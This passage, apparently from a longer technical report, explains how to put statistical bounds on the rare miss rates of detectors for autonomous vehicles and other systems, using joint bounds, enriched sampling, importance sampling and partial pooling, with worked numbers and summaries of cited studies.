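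A company makes a different claim if it publishes 20 separate bounds and says that all hold. It also needs this claim to use the vehicle only in the conditions where the detector passed. If all 20 slices are slightly worse than their targets, the detector has practically no chance of passing every test. But it has a 64% chance of passing at least one, and the company would then approve the vehicle for conditions where the detector misses its target.

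To have 95% confidence in K bounds jointly, engineers can allow each bound a 5%/K chance of being wrong. This works even if the slices are not independent. Each slice then needs about

ln(K / 0.05) / p

encounters without a miss, where p is its target rate. That is 3.0/p for one slice, 6.0/p for 20 and 7.6/p for 100. With a fixed number of encounters, the bounds rise instead. After 300 wheelchair users without a miss, the bound is 1.0% if wheelchair users are the only slice, 2.0% if they are one of 20 and 2.5% if they are one of 100. K has to include every slice the engineers looked at, even those they left out of the report.

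### How far the data went in recent studies

Three recent studies, with very different amounts of data, computed separate bounds for parts of their data. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* had the most because it used a driving simulator. The researchers drove a simulated car towards a stationary Toyota Prius 500 times and recorded 181,000 detection results. They divided the results into bins by distance, calculated a Clopper-Pearson interval for each bin and split the permitted error equally among the bins.

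Each five-metre-wide bin has about 4,300 results. With 42 such bins, the joint 95% bound for a bin where the detector missed nothing would be about 0.16%. But each bin contains only 500 approaches to the same car, and counting approaches instead of images raises the bound to 1.3%.

Narrower bins have less data and therefore wider intervals. In wider bins, the chance of detection varies more between the near and far ends, and an interval for the bin's average does not cover that variation. The researchers estimated the variation, widened each interval accordingly, and used the intervals to predict how often an automatic braking system would avoid a collision. At every bin width they tried, the predicted range contained the rate measured in 500 further simulated runs, 330 of which ended in a crash. Predictions from simple estimates, without intervals, did not contain the measured rate at any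 bin width.

Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, studied software that identifies what a user wants from a digital assistant and reuses a stored answer when it is confident enough. He looked for a guarantee, at 90% confidence, that the software would wrongly reuse an answer for at most 10% of requests. Of eight types of request, only calendar queries, which had 167 examples, got their own guarantee. The other seven had between 32 and 78 examples each, and Basu estimates that about 120 are needed.

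Basu's estimate comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The exact binomial method needs only 22 examples without an error, or 42 for joint bounds on all eight types, so some of the types with fewer examples might have qualified. A second dataset had at most 16 examples per type, too few by either method. The target was very lenient for road safety. For a target of 0.1%, even Basu's 549 examples across all eight types would be too few.

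*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) describes software that silences alarms for a dangerous heart rhythm when it judges them to be false. Syed and Yasaei wanted 95% confidence that at most 5% of the silenced alarms were genuine. Across three repetitions of the experiment, 180 of 6,133 silenced alarms (2.9%) were genuine among patients with complete recordings, compared with 16 of 213 (7.5%) in the smaller group, where the pulse or blood pressure signal was missing. The overall rate stayed within the 5% limit in every repetition, but the smaller group's rate exceeded it in two of the three.

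Syed and Yasaei conclude that groups this small cannot support their own guarantees. Each repetition had only about 70 silenced alarms that lacked the signal, and even one genuine alarm among them would put the exact 95% bound above 5%, before any correction for testing several groups.

The study also shows why corrections are necessary when engineers use the same data to choose among many options. Syed and Yasaei compared 59 possible thresholds for silencing an alarm. When they chose one using exact bounds without a correction, the share of genuine alarms exceeded the limit on new data in three of 14 runs. With the correction, it never did. But a finer search over 885 combinations of settings required such a strict correction that only one of 15 runs qualified when they chose and certified the settings on separate data. When they used the selection data to decide how fine the search should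 be, eight runs qualified.

Syed and Yasaei point out that the hospital could leave on every alarm that has a missing signal, with little downside. A vehicle can't exclude wheelchair users in this way, because it can't control whom it encounters.

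## Enriched test sets and importance weighting

Engineers who need evidence about a rare slice can collect an enriched sample, a test set in which rare cases are deliberately more frequent than in use. Weighting is easy to confuse with enrichment, but it adds no new cases. Engineers can weight the results of an enriched sample so that each kind of case counts as much as it does in use, which corrects the overall miss rate. They can also give extra weight to the few rare cases in an ordinary sample, but this provides no further evidence about the slice.

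### Testing more of the rare cases

Suppose wheelchair users make up 0.1% of encounters. The engineers can afford to test 10,000 encounters, and the detector misses nobody. The 95% upper bounds depend on how they divide the tests:

| Wheelchair users tested | Others tested | Bound on the overall miss rate | Bound for wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,990 | 0.030% | 26% |
| 300 | 9,700 | 0.031% | 1.0% |
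| 3,000 | 7,000 | 0.043% | 0.10% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.060% | 0.060% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.033% |

Sampling 10,000 road users in proportion to use yields ten wheelchair users. This makes the overall bound as low as 10,000 tests allow, but the detector might miss a quarter of wheelchair users. Replacing 290 of the other road users with wheelchair users cuts the bound on the slice from 26% to 1% and hardly changes the overall bound. Splitting the sample evenly between wheelchair users and other road users gives a bound of about 0.06% both on the slice and overall.

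The bounds for wheelchair users come from the exact formula for a clean test. The overall bound needs a separate derivation because the mix of people in an enriched sample differs from the mix on the road. For each separately sampled group, or stratum, let s be its share of encounters in use, n the number of its encounters in the test and p its miss rate. The overall miss rate is the sum of s × p over all strata. The chance of a clean test is the product of the terms (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−E), where E is the sum of n × p, the expected number of misses in the test. For a clean test to have at least a 5% chance, E can be at most ln 20, or about 3.

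The bound is therefore the highest overall miss rate possible when the test has three expected misses. Each expected miss in a stratum adds s/n to the overall miss rate, so the worst case puts all three in the stratum where s/n is highest:

overall bound = 3 × max(s / n)

In the half-and-half sample, s/n is 0.999/5,000 for the other road users and 0.001/5,000 for wheelchair users, so the bound is 3 × 0.0002 = 0.06%. In the proportional sample, s/n is 1/10,000 in both strata, and the formula reduces to the rule of three. If the engineers tested no wheelchair users, the slice could add its full 0.1% to the overall miss rate, and the bound would be 0.13%.

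The formula applies only if no stratum has a miss. After a miss, the engineers can split the 5% chance of error among the strata, compute a Clopper-Pearson bound for each, and add up the bounds, weighting each by its stratum's share. With one miss in the half-and-half sample, the overall bound is 0.074% if the person missed is a wheelchair user and 0.11% if the person is another road user.

An enriched sample also gives a more stable bound when the mix of road users changes. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell et al., 1992) gives formulas for adjusting a failure estimate when assumptions about a program's inputs change. The bound for clean strata allows a similar adjustment. Suppose the vehicle moves to a hospital district where wheelchair users make up 1% of encounters, and the miss rate within each stratum stays the same. The half-and-half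 sample still gives an overall bound of about 0.06%. With the proportional sample, the bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.3%, because that sample provides so little information about wheelchair users.

### The cost of the search

If one in 1,000 encounters involves a wheelchair user, finding 5,000 such encounters means searching about 5 million. Annotators need to label only the 10,000 encounters in the test, but a person or a program has to search all 5 million.

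On this scale the engineers will probably use software to find wheelchair users. They can't use the detector under test, because the sample would then contain only people it detects. Another search tool may also miss some people. If it recognises nine in ten wheelchair users, the 0.06% bound applies only to those it recognises. If the detector missed all the others, its miss rate on the slice would be at least 10%.

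The engineers could treat the people the tool overlooks, who make up 10% of the slice, as a separate stratum. To bound the whole slice's failure rate at 1%, they need n of these people such that 3 × 0.1/n is at most 1%, so n must be at least 30. Only one encounter in 10,000 involves such a person, so annotators would have to search about 300,000 encounters by hand. But those encounters would contain about 300 wheelchair users, enough for a 1% bound without the tool.

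The result is the same for a tool that recognises 95% of wheelchair users. The tool reduces the work only if the engineers already know that the share of wheelchair users it fails to recognise is well below the target miss rate. It can still be an easy way to find people whom the detector misses.

### Weighting the results back

Suppose the detector misses 50 of the 5,000 wheelchair users in the half-and-half sample and five of the 5,000 other people. It has missed 55 of 10,000, or 0.55%, but that would be its overall miss rate only on a road where half the people use wheelchairs.

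To correct it, the engineers give each case an importance weight, which is its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the sample. The weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for a wheelchair user and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for anyone else. They add up the weights of the missed people and divide by the number tested:

(50 × 0.002 + 5 × 1.998) / 10,000 = 0.10%

The miss rate for wheelchair users is 1% with or without weights, because everyone in the slice has the same weight.

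Unequal weights make an average less precise. If every result has the same variance v, the variance of the weighted average is v × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)². An unweighted average of n results has variance v/n, so the effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The half-and-half sample has an effective size of about 5,010. The 5,000 wheelchair users add almost nothing to the estimate of the overall rate because their weights are tiny.

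### Giving ten people more weight

Engineers who have only the proportional sample of 10,000 people might report a "balanced" miss rate, in which the ten wheelchair users count for half. Each of the ten then has a weight of 0.05, and each of the others has a weight of about 0.00005. The weights add up to 1 and their squares add up to about 0.025, so the effective sample size is about 1/0.025 = 40. This means the balanced miss rate is about as precise as an equally weighted average from 40 people.

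They also know no more about wheelchair users than before. They have still tested ten, and the bound for the slice is still 26%.

Even an effective sample size of 40 is too large for calculating a bound. The rule of three would give 3/40, or 7.5%, for the balanced miss rate. But a detector that misses 15% of wheelchair users and nobody else has a balanced miss rate of 7.5%, and it has a 20% chance of finding all ten wheelchair users in the test set. The correct bound is 13%, half the 26% bound for wheelchair users alone. The formula for effective sample size assumes that results vary equally in all groups, which is wrong when one group has a much higher miss rate.

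Weighted results look even more certain when no failures occur in the test. Every weighted result is then zero, so the estimate and its sample variance are also zero, and a Wald interval again shrinks to the single point 0%.

A valid bound must include the largest weight, W. After N clean trials drawn at random from the enriched mix, the miss rate in that mix is at most 3/N at 95% confidence. The miss rate in use is at most W times as high, so its bound is 3W/N. For the half-and-half sample, W is about 2 and the bound is again 0.06%. This formula is equivalent to the one for clean strata, since s/n is the weight divided by N.

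### Importance sampling in simulation

In a simulator, engineers can create rare situations instead of searching for them. Let p(x) be the probability of a scenario x in use and q(x) the probability with which the engineers draw it for a test. The distribution q is called the proposal. After N runs, the importance-sampling estimate of the failure probability is

(1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that failed

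This estimate is correct on average, provided that the proposal can draw every scenario that both occurs in use and leads to a failure.

The ideal proposal draws only failures, each in proportion to its frequency in use. If μ is the failure probability, then q(x) = p(x)/μ for every failure and zero for everything else. Every run fails and has weight μ, so a single run gives the exact answer. Building this proposal would require knowing μ and all the failures in advance, so practical methods try to approximate it.

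The potential gain is large because plain sampling, which draws scenarios as often as they occur in use, needs many failures for a precise estimate. The estimate's relative error is about one over the square root of the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% takes about 100 failures and an error of 1% takes 10,000. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, point out that an error of 1% takes ten billion runs when the failure probability is one in a million. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, reached a 10% relative error with one forty-third of the runs that plain sampling needs. In an experiment on how often a classifier misreads traffic signs, the saving was more than 600-fold.

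In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tried to find good proposals for systems that make many decisions in a row. At each time step, a neural network selects a disturbance based on the current state of the simulation, such as a shift in the position at which a car perceives a pedestrian. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q over all its steps. They compared this method with plain sampling and with the cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly refits the proposal to the worst runs so far. Each method had ten trials of 50,000 runs.

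| Simulated system | Failure probability | Average error, plain sampling | Average error, cross-entropy | Average error, state-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1 in 51,000 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a crosswalk | 1 in 17,000 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding each other | 1 in 45,000 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | 1 in 15,000 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

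With plain sampling, a trial on the pendulum produces about one failure on average, so more than a third of such trials would give an estimate of zero. The reference values are also estimates, from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs produced about 200 failures, which gives the reference value an uncertainty of 7%. The new method's 6% error is no larger than that uncertainty.

### When the proposal skips a region

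Suppose a vehicle fails in one scenario in 10,000, with half of the failures in low sun and half in heavy rain. If the proposal distribution never draws heavy rain, the estimate converges to one in 20,000. Further runs reduce the estimate's variance but don't correct this bias.

This happened in the pendulum test, where the pendulum can fall left or right but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, but they varied by only about five percentage points across the ten trials, so someone who saw only these results would have thought them reliable. Arief and colleagues warn that such underestimates are dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

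A proposal that produces plenty of failures can also be badly wrong, as Innes and Ramamoorthy found when they simulated a car following another at 70 km/h. The car in front brakes suddenly, and the car behind has to detect it and stop. None of 10,000 plain runs ended in a crash. They then tried a naive proposal, in which the detector sees the car ahead with 50% probability at every step, and an adaptive one, which lowers the chance of detection only when the cars are close.

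| Proposal | Crashes in 100 runs | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 18% of the estimate |
| Adaptive | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 76% of the estimate |

The naive proposal produced more crashes and a smaller relative error, but its estimate was more than 30 orders of magnitude lower. The true value is unknown, but the naive estimate rose about 18,000-fold when the researchers increased the number of runs to 1,000, which suggests that the first estimate was far too low. In a typical crash under the naive proposal, the detector also misses the car ahead at long range, which it would rarely do in use. If the real miss rate there is 1%, each of these misses multiplies the weight by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. A coin toss at every step almost never produces the crashes that matter, in which the detector works until the cars are close and then fails many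 times in a row.

### A guarantee for weighted results

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against skipped regions by sampling from two distributions. With probability α they draw a scenario from a region where they expect failures, and otherwise they draw it from the operational distribution. This defensive mixture can produce every scenario that occurs in use. Since q(x) is at least (1 − α) × p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α).

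They then derive an upper bound that holds with confidence 1 − β:

M + √(2V × ln(2/β) / N) + 7W × ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Here M is the average of the weighted results, V is their sample variance and W is 1/(1 − α), the highest possible weight. The printed theorem has the last term under the square root, but the proof gives the form above. The ordinary binomial formula does not apply, because a weighted result can take values other than 0 and 1.

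If no run fails, M and V are zero, so the bound equals its last term. With 10,000 runs, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, that is 0.17%. The simpler formula for this case, 3W/N, gives 0.06%. The new bound is useful when some runs fail and those failures have small weights, because V is then small.

In the first experiment, a car had to brake behind another. The researchers calculated the starting distances and speeds from which the car should be able to stop if it braked hard, then simulated it braking much more gently. It crashed in 0.845% of 100 million plain runs. With ten times as many runs, the gap between the importance-sampling bound and the true rate shrank about tenfold, while the gap for an ordinary binomial bound shrank only about threefold.

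For a simulated drone, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% with plain sampling, compared with a true rate of about 1.37%. Some failures fell outside the region where the researchers expected them, so the draws from the operational distribution were necessary. Both systems fail in roughly 1% of cases, so the experiments don't show how much the method would save at a target of 0.1% or lower.

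### Adaptive sampling at Waymo

In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) at Waymo, a driverless taxi company, used importance sampling to choose among 44,911 recorded segments of real driving. Each segment had 32 simulated continuations. They counted a segment as a failure if its continuations came too close to a collision, and set the threshold so that exactly 1% of segments failed. Because they had results for every segment, they could compare each estimate with the true rate.

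The method first uses the equivalent of 50 full evaluations to learn which segments are risky. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result for one segment from the results for similar ones. To save computing time, it evaluates some segments with only five continuations. It then draws about 2,250 segments, favouring those with a high predicted risk, and weights the results. Every segment has some chance of being selected, so the estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are poor.

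The sample contained 51% of all the failures, compared with 5% for random selection. The relative variance of the estimated failure rate (its variance divided by the square of the true rate) was 0.0085, compared with 0.135 for the random baseline. The paper describes this as a 15-fold improvement, but the baseline was weaker than ordinary random sampling. It drew segments according to random scores, and the unequal weights probably added to its variance. By the binomial formula, 2,250 equally likely draws at a failure rate of 1% give a relative variance of 0.044, so the improvement over ordinary random sampling is about fivefold.

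The method also needs a graded measure of danger, such as the time to a collision. Sinha and colleagues call this a limitation, and it would matter for a test that records only whether the detector found each person.

### Finding failures without estimating their rate

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck while random noise shifts the car's perceived position. They compared plain sampling with two search methods. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find noise that leads to a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise patterns found so far.

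| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The researchers did not weight the collisions by how likely the noise was, so neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash. Only the plain runs support a bound, which by the rule of three is 0.15% for this manoeuvre and noise. Engineers can use the search results to find what to fix. In four of nine collisions found by diffusion-based sampling, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

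Adaptive stress testing found the most collisions, but they were less varied and tended to repeat a single pattern. The noise it used was also much less likely than the noise from diffusion-based sampling. Engineers who wanted to weight its results would face the same problem as with the pendulum.

### What simulation leaves unproved about real sensors

None of these simulations shows how often a real detector misses a real person. The Waymo study simulated how vehicles and people move, not what the sensors record. In the truck study, noise moves the other car's apparent position but never makes the car disappear. The size of the noise comes from an assumed formula, not from measurements. Warner and colleagues intend the noise as an upper limit on the errors of any sensor that meets its specification, and they don't examine the gap between simulation and reality.

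Innes and Ramamoorthy came closer to using a real detector. They ran one on real images from KITTI, because simulated camera images differ visibly from real ones. They then trained a small neural network on the results for 37,498 labelled obstacles. The network predicts the chance of detection from an obstacle's type, position, rotation and visibility, and it replaces the detector in the simulator.

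The network predicted the detector's misses only moderately well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its inputs don't include the weather, the time of day or reflections from the road, and the researchers admit that the labels probably don't capture everything that affects detection. The simulation also draws each miss independently once the state of the scene is known, much as Salay and colleagues did for their stopped car. The crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ depends on this assumption. If the detector failed to recognise one car in a million at every distance, the true probability would be about 200 million times higher.

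DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains the method with the defensive mixture in plain language and states that the guarantee holds only if the simulator represents the real system well enough and the assumed operational distribution is appropriate. Simulation is therefore better suited to estimating how often a miss leads to a collision, one of the factors in the target miss rate, than to estimating the miss rate itself, which has to come from real sensor data.

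### Recording how cases were chosen

Engineers can also apply importance weights to real images, but only if they know how likely each image was to enter the test set. For nuImages, they would need to account for two selection methods. Fong and colleagues report that the dataset's makers drew about 25% of its 93,000 images uniformly from their recordings and selected the other 75% by active learning, picking images on which a detector was uncertain. They favoured rare classes such as bicycles, along with rain, snow and darkness, and spread the selection across places and times.

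These percentages are not enough to calculate weights. An image's weight is its share of the original recordings divided by its chance of being selected, so the makers would have to record that chance for every image, as well as the size of the collection they drew from. If they took only the images with the highest uncertainty, the others had no chance of entering through active learning, and only the uniform draw represents them. The record must also cover later removals, such as the images the makers discarded as too light or too dark, and weighting cannot correct for a kind of image that was removed completely.

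They would need to record at least which images came from the uniform draw. About 23,250 did, and apart from the later removals, these are a fair sample of the recordings. If a detector missed nothing in them, the 95% upper bound on the share of images with a miss would be 3/23,250, or 0.013%, treating the images as independent. Adding the actively selected images would not lower this bound. The whole set is a defensive mixture with α = 0.75, so the highest possible weight is 4 and the bound would be 3 × 4/93,000, which is also 0.013%.

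The actively selected images contain more of the rare classes, but engineers can't treat the bicycles in them as a random sample of bicycles. Images with high detector uncertainty are probably harder than average, which would make the measured miss rate too high. But when a detector misses a cyclist completely, its uncertainty score for the image may be low. Active learning would then leave that image out, which would make the measured miss rate too low.

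A company that builds its own enriched test set can avoid these problems by selecting encounters at random with probabilities that it chooses and records. For example, it could label every encounter in which a search tool detects a wheelchair, with a relative weight of 1, and a random 1% of the others, with a relative weight of 100. If the detector misses a wheelchair user in a labeled encounter that the search tool also missed, that miss would count as 100.

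## Pooling similar slices and adding machine-labelled data

Engineers who cannot find more encounters with wheelchair users may still have thousands of labelled encounters with people pushing prams or riding bicycles, and millions of unlabelled ones. Either source can lower the upper bound on the failure rate for wheelchair users, but only if the engineers make an assumption about how the two kinds of encounter are related.

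### Complete pooling

Suppose the engineers test 20 slices, including wheelchair users, on 300 encounters each, and the detector misses nobody. Complete pooling treats this as one test of 6,000 encounters. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 3/6,000, or 0.05%.

This bound applies to the equally weighted average of the 20 miss rates. It holds even if the rates differ, because the chance of seeing no misses depends almost entirely on their sum. But the average would also be 0.05% if 19 slices had a miss rate of zero and one had a miss rate of 1%. The 300 encounters with wheelchair users gave a bound of 1% on their own, so adding the other 5,700 encounters does not lower the bound for that slice. The only benefit of pooling is that the 1% bound now holds for all 20 slices jointly, whereas computing a bound for each slice separately and correcting for the 20 comparisons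 would give 2% each.

To claim 0.05% for wheelchair users, the engineers have to assume that all 20 slices have the same miss rate. The clean results are weak evidence for this, because a detector that missed one wheelchair user in 200 and nobody else would still pass all 20 tests about one time in five.

Real detectors can differ greatly between slices. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, ran the detector YOLOv12 on validation images from BDD100K and counted each labelled person as a trial:

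| Conditions | People | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 8,549 | 35% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 1,484 | 35% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 157 | 42% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 17 | 77% |

The 22 people in fog have almost no effect on the pooled rate. Yet they are enough to show a problem: if the detector missed half of all people in fog, it would miss 17 or more of 22 less than 1% of the time. (This assumes independent trials, and some of the 22 may share an image.)

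CUBICS estimates the miss rate for each situation separately, without using data from the others. Its prior counts as two extra trials, one success and one failure, so the estimated miss rate in fog is 18/24, or 75%. The data contain only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. With the prior, the estimated miss rate is 67% rather than 100%, and a high uncertainty score signals that engineers should collect more data. When the system is unsure which situation it is in, CUBICS splits each result among the possible ones. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that each added condition multiplies the number of situations, so many have little data and estimates that mostly reflect the prior. They suggest using hierarchical models to share evidence between situations.

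### Partial pooling

Partial pooling treats slices as related but not identical. In its standard form, the beta-binomial model, the miss rates of all slices come from one beta distribution with parameters a and b. After k misses in n encounters, the updated distribution for a slice has parameters a + k and b + n − k, and its mean is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore has the same effect as a + b earlier encounters, a of which were misses. The slice's own data get a weight of n / (a + b + n), and the family average gets the rest.

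Suppose large slices, such as pedestrians and cyclists, have an average miss rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that their rates have a standard deviation of 0.1%, after subtracting the variation due to chance in each test. A beta distribution with this mean, μ, and standard deviation, τ, has

a + b = μ(1 − μ) / τ² − 1

which is about 1,000 here. The prior is therefore roughly Beta(1, 999).

After 300 encounters with wheelchair users without a miss, the prior updates to Beta(1, 1,299), whose 95th percentile is 0.23%. The exact bound from the 300 encounters alone is 1%. Getting an exact bound of 0.23% without the prior would take 1,299 encounters without a miss, so the prior is equivalent to 999 of them.

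Most of the improvement comes from the prior, which would give 0.30% if the engineers had tested no wheelchair users at all. With other priors, the result changes accordingly:

| Prior | Average miss rate across slices | 95th percentile before the test | After 300 clean encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 28% | 0.96% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 3.0% | 0.75% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.23% |
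| Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.01% | 0.030% | 0.029% |

In every row, the standard deviation between slices is about as large as the average. The prior has more influence when the slices vary less, and in the last row the wheelchair test has very little effect.

More variation does not always give a higher bound. Beta(0.1, 99.9) has the same 0.1% mean as Beta(1, 999) and three times the standard deviation, yet after 300 clean encounters its 95th percentile is lower, at only 0.15%. Under this prior, most slices have almost no misses and a few have many, so a clean test suggests that the slice belongs to the majority. At the 99th percentile, the bound is higher for this prior (0.40%) than for Beta(1, 999) (0.35%). As in Winkler and colleagues' contrast-agent example, the result depends on the shape of the prior.

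### How much 20 slices reveal about the family

Engineers have to estimate the variation between slices from data, and clean tests don't help them do this. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a common method, which subtracts the variance expected by chance from the observed variance and replaces a negative result with zero. If all 20 slices are clean, their observed miss rates are identical, so the estimated variation is zero and the calculation returns to complete pooling. But if ten of the slices had a true miss rate of 0.05% and the other ten had a true rate of zero, all 20 tests would still be clean 22% of the time.

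*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how AI models react to rare tool failures, uses the term "empty-tail artifact" for results like these, which show no events only because the sample is small. In its first analysis, no tool failed in any of the 90 test cells at the three lowest failure rates because each cell had too few trials. On an aggregate curve, this looked like a real change in the models' behaviour. The paper recommends routinely checking the number of failures in each cell.

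The number of slices also limits what the engineers can conclude about the family the slices come from, even if they know every slice's miss rate exactly. Suppose all 20 slices have miss rates below 0.3%. That is only 20 clean trials for the family, so by the exact formula, with 95% confidence, up to 14% of the family's slices may still have rates of 0.3% or higher. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 slices, all with rates below 0.3%.

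The engineers' 20 sound slices do not rule out a family in which 86% of slices never have a miss and 14% have a miss rate of 0.3%. In such a family, a slice with no misses in 300 encounters still has a 6% chance of being a bad one, so the engineers could not say with 95% probability that its miss rate is below 0.23%.

The calculation also treats wheelchair users as a random draw from the family of slices, but engineers usually single out a slice because they expect trouble with it, for instance because the training data contain few examples. Dividing pedestrians by clothing colour would produce many more slices but reveal little about how much wheelchair users differ from pedestrians.

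### How pooling treats an outlier

Suppose the detector misses six of the 300 wheelchair users. These results alone give an estimated miss rate of 2%, with a 95% upper bound of 3.9%. With the Beta(1, 999) prior, the estimate falls to 7/1,300, or 0.54%, and the 95th percentile is 0.91%. If the target were 1%, the slice would pass even though the detector missed twice as many people as the three expected at that rate.

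Statisticians call this pull towards the average "shrinkage". It makes estimates more accurate overall, because extreme results in small samples are often partly luck. But when a slice really is worse than the rest, shrinkage makes it look safer than it is. In the BDD100K results, a prior equivalent to 50 people at the overall miss rate of 35% would lower the estimated miss rate for fog from 77% to 48%.

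The upper limit also becomes unreliable for such slices. If the true miss rate for wheelchair users is 0.5%, the pooled limit is too low whenever the detector misses two or fewer of the 300, which happens 81% of the time. This is consistent with the model, because under Beta(1, 999) only about one slice in 150 has a miss rate above 0.5%, and the limit is high enough 95% of the time across the whole family. The limit's errors are concentrated in the slices with the highest miss rates, which a safety test most needs to find.

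Engineers can check whether a result fits the prior. With Beta(1, 999), only about one slice in 7,000 would have six or more misses in 300 encounters. A slice with six misses therefore probably does not belong to this family, and the engineers should go back to the exact bound of 3.9%. The check is weaker for moderately bad slices. About one slice in 19 would have two or more misses, so one such slice in a set of 20 would not look unusual.

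A prior with a heavier tail makes this correction automatically. Suppose the engineers give a 90% probability to Beta(1, 999) and 10% to a uniform prior. After six misses, the probability of the uniform part rises to 77%, the estimate returns to 1.9% and the upper limit to 3.7%. After a clean test, the probability of the uniform part drops to 0.05% and the limit stays at 0.23%. The heavier tail thus keeps the prior from outweighing the misses, but it does not help if a moderately bad slice produces no misses in the test.

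### What studies of small groups found

Research on fairness and medicine has tested partial pooling on groups whose true error rates were known. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) used simulated patients and a hospital dataset of 96,229 admissions. They drew small samples, estimated how well a predictive model worked for each demographic group, and compared these estimates with results from the full data. Their method fits a statistical model to the predictive model's scores, shares information across similar groups, and calculates error rates from the fitted model.

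The estimates generally became more accurate, with the largest gains in the smallest groups. The intervals did less well. A nominal 95% interval contained the true value this often, averaged over all groups:

| Measure | Data | Each group separately | Multilevel models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | Simulated | 92% | 72–75% |
| Ranking accuracy | Hospital | 95% | 86–88% |
| False positive rate | Simulated | 83% | 64–73% |
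| False positive rate | Hospital | 58% | 49–53% |

Miller and colleagues describe their method as slightly overconfident, but the intervals failed badly for false positive rates, which more closely resemble a detector's miss rate. The overall false positive rate in the simulated data was only 1%. The separate intervals come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed data. If a small group has no false positives, neither does any sample drawn from it, so its interval has zero width.

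Miller and colleagues also propose checking how well the pooled model predicts held-out scores, compared with a curve fitted to each group alone. If the pooled model does worse, they recommend revising it or returning to the separate estimates. In two simulated settings, the simplest pooled model's estimates of ranking accuracy had much larger errors than separate estimates, and the check revealed the problem.

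Herlihy and colleagues model each group's error rate directly. In their hospital sample of 5,000 patients, 620 were women over 80, but only six of those women were Hispanic. Their regression uses all patients to estimate the effects of age, sex and ethnicity, adds a separate deviation for each combination, and penalizes large effects. As the penalty increases from zero, the results move from separate estimates for each group toward a single value for all groups.

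This reduced the average error most in groups of 25 or fewer, and two classical shrinkage methods did about as well. The intervals were up to 20% narrower than standard ones and contained the true value about as often as they should. That coverage is also an average over all groups, so it does not show whether the intervals were reliable for the smallest ones. Narrowing a standard interval by 20% would normally take about 56% more data, much less than the tenfold increase needed to lower a bound from 1% to 0.1%.

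Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference between groups in the false negative rate, the medical equivalent of a miss rate. They attribute this to small samples and warn against reading it as equal performance. In a second experiment, on speech recognition, their method moved the highest error rates, those for Black men, towards the average. The shift was larger when they counted the 105 speakers instead of the 4,282 recordings, as a careful analysis should.

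Two more recent studies focus on showing when a group is too small. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares how often an algorithm makes favourable decisions for different groups. It uses a Wald interval for large groups and a Bayesian one for small groups, by default with a flat prior that borrows no information from other groups. For a group of two people, the Wald and bootstrap intervals were about one percentage point wide, while the Bayesian interval was 68 points wide. Ferrara and colleagues did not measure coverage or a reduction in error, but they calculated the smallest group for which any result could be conclusive. If an algorithm rejects 90% of the population, even a group in which it rejects everyone needs at least 35 members to provide evidence of a disadvantage.

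*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) examines how much two models for predicting hospital deaths differ in accuracy across groups of patients. Only 57 of 156 groups were large enough for a reliable comparison, including 75% of those defined by one characteristic and none of those defined by three. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time with ten patients and 95.5% with 100. These intervals are for an index of disagreement and severity. Miller and colleagues' results show that unpooled intervals for a rare miss rate can contain the true value much less often.

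### Letting a machine check the detector

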